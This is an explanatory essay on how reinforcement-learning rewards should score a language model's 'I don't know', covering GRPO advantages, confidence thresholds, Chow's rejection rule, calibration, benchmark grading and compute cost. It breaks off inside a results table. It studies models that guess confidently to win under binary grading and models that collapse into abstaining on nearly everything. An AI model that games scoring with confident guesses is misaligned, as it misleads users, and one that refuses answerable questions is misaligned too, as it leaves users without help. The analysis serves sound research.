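# Whether language models should be penalised or rewarded for saying "I don't know", and how compute cost affects the answer

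## What abstention is, how it is scored in training, and what a response costs

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in stages. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or a second model gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. Choosing the reward is fairly easy when a question has a known solution and the response either matches it or doesn't. Developers also have to choose a reward for "I don't know", and researchers disagree about what it should be.

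Some would give an abstention a score of zero or less, because it used computation and left the question unanswered. Others would score it above a wrong answer, which can mislead the reader. Some would penalise computation separately, whatever the response. Others would have the model state its confidence and let the user decide what to do with the answer. All of these proposals use the same arithmetic, and writing it out makes part of the disagreement look smaller.

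### Why a model might abstain

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum, with "I don't know" at one end and partial answers such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose..." somewhere in the middle. The definition also covers refusals on ethical grounds, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. Those refusals raise a different problem, because the model may well have the answer. In the debate over rewards, an abstention is a response that gives no answer because the model lacks one, or that says the question cannot be answered as asked.

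Even in this narrower sense, abstention covers very different situations. The simplest is a missing fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. They also prove, in a stylised setting, that if a given share of arbitrary facts appears exactly once in the training text, a model trained only to predict the next token will get at least about that share of such facts wrong. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Further reasoning will rarely recover a birthday that the text never contained, so the model might as well abstain immediately.

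Some questions can't be answered as written, for example because they leave out a quantity that the solution needs or refer to "the treaty" without saying which one. Abstaining is then the correct response, and a grader who knows that the question is defective can mark it right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates this case from other abstentions by prompting a second model to label a response "unanswerable" if it gives insufficient information as the reason for not answering, and "abstain" if it withholds an answer in any other way. The label depends only on the stated reason, so a model that wrongly calls a question unanswerable also gets the "unanswerable" label.

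In the remaining case, the model could perhaps solve the problem, but not within the token limit. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, later doubled to 65,536. The model's performance and response length both jumped at that point. Presumably some problems had been out of reach only because of the limit. When a model abstains on such a problem, the token limit is as much the reason as the model's ability, and a higher limit might let it answer.

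Wen and colleagues would classify both the first and last of these cases as low model confidence. That seems too coarse for scoring, because extra computation is wasted when the model lacks a fact but may help it solve a hard problem.

### From a score to a change in the model

This dispute arises most often in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could confirm had been followed. Its reward was binary, meaning that a response earned a fixed positive value if it was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise, including when the model abstained. A ternary reward has separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

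How strongly a given score affects the model depends on the training algorithm. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of responses: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

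Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the response, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage.

Suppose a group of 16 responses contains 4 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 2 abstentions. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers get an advantage of +1.73, while wrong answers and abstentions both get −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong answer. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the mean falls to −0.375, and the advantages become +1.60 for correct answers, +0.44 for abstentions and −0.73 for wrong answers. Abstentions still earn 0, but training now encourages them because the rest of the group did worse on average.

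Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between scores. If all 16 responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If 15 are wrong and one is an abstention that scores higher, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.87, whether the gap is a full point or a hundredth of one. (Implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) include a very small constant to stabilise the standard deviation, which matters only for minute gaps.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that questions with nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect answers have a low standard deviation and so produce larger advantages. A tiny credit for abstaining may therefore push the model strongly towards abstaining on hard questions, which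 is one reason to worry about abstention collapse, where a model comes to abstain on almost everything.

### The confidence threshold

The reward also fixes how sure a model would have to be before answering pays. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention earn a, and a wrong answer lose L points, so that it scores −L. L is the error penalty and a is the abstention reward, which may be negative. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

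p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining earns a for certain. Answering is therefore the better bet when p(1 + L) − L is greater than a, which rearranges to

p > (a + L) / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold.

With L = 1 and a = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so a model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. *TIAR* (2026) identifies this as the scheme of an earlier method, TruthRL, and objects that the threshold stays at 0.5 however difficult the questions are. Its alternative varies the abstention reward with p̂, the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds. The reward is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 at even odds, and −1 when every attempt succeeds. Abstaining and attempting still break even at 0.5, but the reward for making the better choice is larger. *TIAR* also claims that a fixed threshold treats all questions as equally difficult, but a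 harder question has a lower p and is therefore more likely to fall below the threshold.

If L stays at 1 and abstaining loses a quarter of a point (a = −0.25), the threshold drops to 0.75/2, or 0.375. For a model with a 20% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from answering and −0.25 from abstaining, so abstaining is better despite the penalty.

Under the binary reward (L = 0 and a = 0), the threshold is 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that holds whatever the test-taker believes. As long as some available answer would earn the mark, at least one answer has a positive probability of being right, while abstaining has no chance of earning the mark.

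### Penalties and rewards are the same thing on different scales

The threshold is the gap between the scores for abstaining and for a wrong answer, as a fraction of the gap between the scores for a correct answer and a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −L, a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores a, so the two gaps are a + L and 1 + L. In the second example they are 0.75 and 2 points, which gives a threshold of 0.375. Only this fraction matters, so it makes no difference whether the abstention's score is above or below zero.

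This is why "penalise" and "reward" are poor words for the dispute. A score of −0.25 for abstaining encourages abstention if wrong answers score −1 and discourages it if they score 0. In the second case the threshold is −0.25, which is below any possible probability, so the model scores higher by answering even when it is certain to be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues point out that an error penalty of L with a score of 0 for abstaining creates the same incentive as an abstention reward of L/(1 + L) with no error penalty. They test penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to abstention rewards, and hence thresholds, of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a different scale. At a requested threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention scores 0. If the scores are rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1, the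 error penalty is about 5.7.

GRPO makes the equivalence exact for each question. It subtracts the group mean, which removes anything added to every score, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any common multiplier. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 therefore produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, although the first scheme appears to punish errors and the second to reward abstentions. Similarly, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses rewards of +1 and −1 for RLVR, while *Tulu 3* uses a positive reward and 0, but the advantages in GRPO are the same either way. The equivalence no longer holds once the reward includes a fixed penalty for each token, because a penalty of 0.1 matters more when scores span one point than when they span two, and it can also shift the threshold for abstaining.

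### Chow's rule

None of this began with language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents, where worn print can make one numeral look like another. Chow gave the machine the option of rejecting a character and attached a cost to each outcome: an error, a rejection and a correct reading. Agrawala reprinted the paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), together with a sequel from 1970 that states the rule most plainly. Find the most probable character. Reject it if its probability is below 1 − t, where

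t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

A score is a cost with its sign reversed, so a correct answer costs −1, an abstention −a and an error L. Then t = (1 − a)/(1 + L), and 1 − t = (a + L)/(1 + L), which is the threshold above. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version common in machine learning today, in which a correct prediction costs 0 and an error costs 1. If a rejection costs 0.3, it is worth making whenever the highest probability is 0.7 or less.

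Chow also saw that the machine rejects some characters it would have read correctly. The first rejections remove many errors, but removing the last few requires rejecting many more characters. In Chow's setting, a rejected character went to a second scan or a human inspector. In general, whatever happens after an abstention is called the fallback.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Chow's derivation assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. A language model has an estimate at best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that its own scoring rule gives a model an incentive to answer when its chance of being right is above a threshold, but doesn't tell the model what that chance is. Behaviour can also follow a threshold that nobody stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured when Gemma 27B, an open model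 from Google, abstained without being told how sure it had to be to answer. Over 1,000 trials, the model was equally likely to abstain or answer at a confidence of 38.6%. With an error penalty of 1, that would match an abstention reward of about −0.23, though nothing suggests that Google trained the model on such a score. When the prompt did state a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

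Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. Under a stricter test, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast level.

Two more measures describe what abstaining does to a model's results. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers at all, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Here are invented results for three models on the same 100 questions:

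| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average stated confidence when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 56 | 14 | 30 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 19 | 1 | 80 | 20% | 95% | 70% |

Model A is overconfident by 30 points and C is underconfident by 25. B's stated confidence matches its accuracy overall, but it might achieve this by attaching "80%" to every answer, in which case its confidence wouldn't help identify the 14 wrong ones. C has the best selective accuracy but would be little use to most people because it abstains so often. Under a binary reward, A leads with 60 points, followed by B with 56 and C with 19. If each error loses a point and abstaining scores zero, B leads with 42, followed by A with 20 and C with 18. If each abstention also loses a quarter of a point, B still leads with 34.5, while C falls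 to −2.

### What a response costs

The cost of a response is the number of tokens generated multiplied by the price per token. Providers may also charge for reading the prompt, but that charge is the same whether the model answers or abstains.

A model that reasons before it responds generates most of its tokens in that reasoning, called the chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags, with no penalty for length. During training its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that the finished DeepSeek-R1 still reasons more than it needs to on some simple questions.

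The cost of an abstention depends mostly on how long the model reasons first. Suppose a model reasons for 4,000 tokens and then writes a ten-word "I don't know" of perhaps 13 tokens. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, the response costs just over 4 cents, of which the abstention itself accounts for about a hundredth of a cent. A 200-token answer after the same reasoning would have brought the total to 4.2 cents, so abstaining saved less than 5%. If the model had abstained after 100 tokens of reasoning, the whole response would have cost about a tenth of a cent.

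An ordinary RLVR reward does not reflect this difference. An abstention after 100 tokens gets the same score as one after 4,000, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token within each response. The original version of GRPO is a partial exception because it averages over the tokens of a response. When two responses have equal positive advantages, each token of the shorter one is reinforced more strongly. This side effect of the averaging favours longer responses when advantages are negative, because each of their tokens is discouraged less.

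Training takes more compute per question than answering once, because each question needs a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* allowed 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 65,000 tokens per question. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the maximum was 16 responses of 32,768 tokens each, or about 524,000 tokens per question, and this total doubled when the token limit per response was doubled.

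A response that reaches the token limit uses the most tokens and may still contain no answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which deals with short factual questions, counts these truncated responses as errors. At its threshold of 0.85, a truncated response loses 0.85 points, while an "I don't know" just short of the limit scores zero and uses nearly as many tokens.

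## The case for giving "I don't know" no credit

Giving "I don't know" no credit means scoring it no higher than a wrong answer, since only relative scores matter. This puts the confidence threshold for answering at zero or below. Standard RLVR already does this with its binary reward.

More people give "I don't know" no credit than argue for doing so. Santosh Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises developers for penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error in the training that follows next-token prediction. In the preprint behind the talk, which has the same title, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that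 doesn't meaningfully help gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" might score below a partly false answer.

Equal scoring is easier to automate, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution but can't easily check whether a model was right to give up. The preprint opposes binary grading but acknowledges that it combines two things people want, correct answers and a model that covers many questions.

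### Tokens spent without an answer

Someone could go further and argue that an abstention should lose points because it used tokens. The provider pays for thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the user waits without getting an answer. Equal scoring doesn't depend on this claim, and *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeekMath* don't make it.

A wrong answer uses those tokens too, and usually a few more. By the time the model chooses between guessing and abstaining, it has already generated its reasoning, and neither choice gets that computation back. Suppose the reasoning took n tokens, the answer would take k more and the abstention would take m more. With a token cost of c, the average scores are

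answering: p(1 + L) − L − c(n + k)

abstaining: a − c(n + m)

The cost of the reasoning, cn, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining token cost, c(k − m), is the extra cost of writing an answer instead of a short refusal, and it favours abstaining. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer and a 13-token refusal, this is only about 0.19 cents. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one does no harm, guessing is worthwhile whenever it has a better than 1.9% chance of being right.

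Training can still reduce the number of tokens a model uses in future responses, but penalising abstention is a poor way to do it, because the model can avoid the penalty by reasoning for just as long and then guessing. To save computation, the model has to stop sooner, which is a reason to penalise token use in every response, whether it ends in an answer or in "I don't know".

The complaint that "I don't know" leaves the user without an answer has a similar weakness, because a wrong answer also leaves the user without the right one. The user may not realise that the answer is wrong, whereas someone who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up what an acronym stands for with making up a lift's capacity limit.

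### Guesses that turn out right

Unlike an abstention, a guess has some chance of giving the user the right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing raises the model's accuracy over thousands of questions. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that guessing scores higher than abstaining under binary scoring.

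How much a user gains from a model's guesses depends on how good they are. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once without mentioning the scoring, and once telling the model that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
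|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, or about 250 questions, while its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, or about 2,400 questions. That is nearly ten new errors for every new correct answer. If an abstention scores zero, the trade is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good.

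The same figures suggest that the model had chosen its abstentions fairly well. It was right about 43% of the time when it answered without being pressed, but about 9% of the time when it guessed on questions it would otherwise have declined. Equal scoring treats these two groups of questions alike. The 9% figure is approximate, since the instruction may also have changed some answers that the model would have given anyway.

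The argument for giving "I don't know" no credit is much stronger when wrong guesses do almost no harm, for example when a program can test each answer and discard the failures. A user who asks a factual question usually has no such program.

### Attempts that teach the model something

The best argument for equal scoring concerns training rather than use. In GRPO a model learns from the responses it writes, so it can't learn a solution that it never tries to find. Suppose it has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If all 16 responses in a group are attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

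1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

If the model abstains in 14 of the 16 samples and answers in only two, the chance of at least one success falls to about 4%. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success, but a group of only abstentions provides no training signal.

Even a small reward for abstaining could teach a model to give up on hard problems. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.05, the model scores better on average by abstaining whenever its chance of success is below 5%. A model with a 2% chance should therefore abstain at its current ability. But training is meant to raise that 2%, and rewarding the model for abstaining could keep it from improving.

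Repeated failure also doesn't show that a problem is out of reach. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which answered without a long chain of thought, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A developer who had rewarded the earlier model for declining to count letters might have taught it to give up on a problem that only needed a better method.

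A model that is missing a fact usually can't discover a method for working it out. If it guesses 16 different dates for an unknown birthday, it has about a 4% chance of including the right one. GRPO would strongly reinforce a correct guess, along with whatever reasoning led up to it. The model might learn one birthday, but it would also learn to state dates it doesn't know. So the value of trying is a much stronger reason to score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer in mathematics or programming than on questions about obscure facts.

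Even where it makes sense to score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, the rule may not need to be permanent. A developer could give abstentions no credit while the model's success rate is still rising and introduce some credit later. Only training experiments can show how many solvable problems a model loses when abstentions earn credit.

### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made the commercial argument in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), an essay in The Conversation. The essay responds to the OpenAI preprint, which proposes scoring tests so that models abstain when they are unsure. Xing argues that users expect an answer to almost anything, and that many would quickly go elsewhere if ChatGPT declined even 30% of their queries. This is a prediction about whether a company would keep its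 users, and it doesn't imply that guessing serves them better.

Xing presents the 30% as a conservative estimate based on the preprint, but Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how many queries a model would decline. Their closest figure is in the birthday example, where they suppose that a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the training text. That figure concerns one kind of fact and bounds an error rate rather than an abstention rate. They mention 30% only to report that all reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, were below 30% accuracy.

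A share of facts wouldn't translate into a share of queries anyway. People presumably ask about famous birthdays more often than obscure ones, and models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong. Many requests, such as rewriting an email, don't depend on a single fact. But a model can abstain far more than 30% of the time when the questions are obscure enough. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. We can't infer much from either figure about everyday use of ChatGPT. The rate also depends on the confidence threshold, which the developer can lower.

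Xing could be right about users even if the 30% figure is wrong. An abstention disappoints users immediately, whereas they may notice a wrong answer only weeks later, or never. A company that judges a model by whether people come back might therefore find that guessing keeps more users, even if it leaves them worse off. But users who catch errors may leave too, so the comparison has to include both losses. Without a measurement of either, the worry about revenue is plausible but a weak basis for deciding what a model should learn to do.

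### The cost of knowing when to abstain

Xing also objects that a model needs extra computation to estimate its uncertainty, which would be expensive across millions of queries a day. This cost is separate from the cost of saying "I don't know", which takes a dozen or so tokens. The model also has to estimate its uncertainty on the questions it goes on to answer, so rewarding abstention would affect computing costs only indirectly.

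Some methods of deciding when a model should abstain are expensive. Kalai and colleagues tested one on four leading models. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent, which takes at least twice as much compute as answering once. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, which they attribute to the models' reasoning. For GPT-5, the reported scores imply that the method reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%.

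Some of that benefit doesn't require a second response. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50%, GPT-5's net score (correct answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions) rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with a single response. Adding the second response and the comparison raised it to 0.30. Stating the threshold therefore accounted for roughly half of the improvement, although the model may have reasoned for longer once it knew the scoring.

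OpenAI replies more generally that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. The preprint gives a more extreme example, a request to decrypt a securely encrypted message. A model would have to break the cipher to answer, but could easily recognise that it can't do so.

This only partly answers Xing, because calibration can take little compute and still be useless. According to the preprint, a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass the preprint's basic calibration test even if it had learned nothing about the language. To abstain usefully, a model has to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. OpenAI concedes that a model with some knowledge of Māori has more work to do than one with none, because it has to determine how confident it is. Such cases do require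 extra compute, but the amount depends on the method, and Xing's argument works only if that amount is large.

### Falling prices

Xing anticipates the objection that computation will get cheaper, and answers that estimating uncertainty would cost more than guessing whatever the price of hardware. The price has since fallen a lot. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

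The rate varies widely. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 3.23-fold a year on a mathematics competition and another that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

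Xing is right that a fall in price doesn't change the ratio. If checking doubles the cost of a question, it does so whether the question costs 30 cents or 0.04 cents. But the extra cost falls from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, and that is the amount to compare with the harm of a wrong answer. That harm, for example from a wrong capacity limit for a lift, has not fallen 13-fold each year as the price has. If we combine GPT-5's results from the two-answer method with these prices, purely to show scale, checking 100 questions would have cost an extra $30 at the old price and would cost an extra 4 cents at the new one. At either price, it would prevent about 30 errors and lose 7 correct answers.

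The ratio still matters to a company that competes on price. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the three largest AI companies all cut prices within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's input price from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. A rival that doubled its computation to check every answer would have trouble matching such cuts. Epoch's estimate also holds the benchmark score fixed, so a company that keeps moving to stronger models may not see its bill fall nearly as fast.

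## The case for ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer

The opposing view starts from the harm wrong answers do. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, make the fullest case for building this ranking into the scores developers use. Their 2025 preprint sets out the argument, and the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 adds an experiment.

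The ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses L, an abstention can score anything between −L and 1, so the confidence threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who gives 0.01 points for an abstention and deducts nothing for errors satisfies the ranking with a threshold of 1%. A developer who gives nothing for an abstention and deducts nine points for each error also satisfies it, with a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague and propose putting the exact scores in the question.

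### Why next-word prediction leaves errors

Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They relate generating a text to an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. For the judging task they use the model's own probabilities: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Half of the texts to judge are valid and half are errors picked at random. They prove that

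share of generated texts with errors ≥ 2 × share of texts misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model's texts land above the cut-off and how often real texts do. Training pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off would improve the model's predictions.

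Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The model can't distinguish the true date from the other 364, so it misjudges whether a date is correct in about half of the cases. Doubling that rate gives an error rate of 1, which fits the intuition that a model forced to name the date will nearly always be wrong.

The first section gave their bound for such facts in rough form: the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once. It rests on a method of Alan Turing's, which estimates the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen once. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many it never saw. With N training examples, a share s seen once and |E| wrong answers to each question, the full bound (which holds with at least 99% probability) is

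error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms add up to about 0.01. A well-calibrated model would therefore get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a model from guessing. In their supplementary proofs, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that has memorised every answer in its training text. When asked for a birthday it has never seen, the model abstains as often as the people who wrote such texts would, and otherwise picks a date at random. It has learned how often people decline to answer, which has little to do with which information the model lacks.

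These errors aren't inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues note that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. Such a system would imitate its training text poorly, so later training has to give up some of this early calibration to make a model more like that system. They attribute the errors that survive later training to the way developers score models.

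### Why guessing wins under binary grading

Under binary grading, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This result, which Kalai and colleagues call Observation 1, holds for any question with a finite set of plausible responses, as long as the grader gives every abstention 0 and at least one other response 1.

The proof adds up each response's chance of being correct. At least one of them must be correct, so

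sum over all r of Pr(r is correct) ≥ Pr(at least one r is correct) = 1

If finitely many probabilities sum to 1, at least one must be above zero. So at least one response has a positive chance of being correct, and its expected score is above 0.

The paper calls the proof trivial, and the result depends mostly on its assumptions. It doesn't cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. One question in a well-known bias test is who probably planted a bomb, when the only information is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene, and the answer scored as correct is "I don't know". The proof also ignores the compute each response uses. If points are deducted for tokens, guessing a birthday at random is worthwhile only if the deduction for the extra tokens is less than 1/365 of a point. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the result, because guessing still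 scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares this to a school exam. A student who wrote "John Smith" for every unknown name in American history might gain about one point in a whole school career, and would lose no marks. Few students do it, because they would be embarrassed. Embarrassment penalises wrong answers, which the exam does not, and a model under binary grading has no equivalent. The essay applies the same reasoning to next-word prediction, where it fits less well because training scores the probability the model gave to the actual next word, and so penalises confident wrong predictions.

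### How benchmarks score an abstention

The ten benchmarks in the review by Kalai and colleagues come from four leaderboards that were prominent in mid-2025. Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know", and WildBench is a partial exception. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice exams, and BBH uses either multiple choice or exact matching. MATH and Omni-MATH compare the final answer with a known solution, while Humanity's Last Exam mixes multiple-choice questions with ones graded this way. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. SWE-bench tests whether the model's code fixes each of 2,294 software problems. Broken code and an admission that the model couldn't find a fix both score zero, although the broken code may waste hours of an engineer's time.

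Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. HELM, the source of one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know", and some newer leaderboards deduct points for errors. But the paper focuses on the scores that developers advertise. Specialised tests for made-up answers already exist, and the paper argues that a few of these can't offset a much larger number of tests that reward guessing.

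Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues explain why this can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration is perfect when all its answers are wrong and the worst possible when they are all right.

In the post that accompanied the preprint, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

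| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each error loses L points, the two models tie when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, or L ≈ 0.04, so deducting a twentieth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini first. At a full point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, both below the zero that a model would score by abstaining on every question.

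The models differ in many ways besides how readily they guess, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference. It does show that accuracy depends on both a model's knowledge and its readiness to guess. The results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in the previous section separate these two factors. o4-mini had the higher accuracy without instructions, but GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy when the question included an instruction to make a best guess.

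### Putting the score in the question

That instruction is what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, meaning the question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. A closed rubric leaves the scoring unstated. For a threshold of 75%, their open rubric instructs the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and states that an abstention will count as 75% correct. An alternative wording gives the equivalent penalty of 3 points for an error.

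Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. India's engineering and medical entrance exams have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Students knew the penalty and could adjust to it. Closed rubrics are unfair because they hide the penalty, so a model has to guess how cautious to be. Of the three invented models in the first section's table, A won under a binary reward and B won when errors lost a point. If the question stated the penalty, a single model could guess freely in the first test and hold back in the second.

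With an open rubric, developers also don't have to agree on how harmful an error is. The right penalty depends on the question and on who is asking, and they would probably never settle on one number. Kalai and colleagues argue that a stated threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and still allow objective grading. A model has what they call behavioural calibration if it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. A tester can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

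They would add these instructions to benchmarks that developers already use, including SWE-bench, because a new hallucination benchmark would leave the incentives in the old ones unchanged.

### The experiment with four models

The *Nature* version tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method is the consistency check described in the previous section, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no rubric and then with stated error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The average scores per question for the two lower penalties were:

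| Model | Method | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | With check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | With check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
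| Grok 4 | With check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
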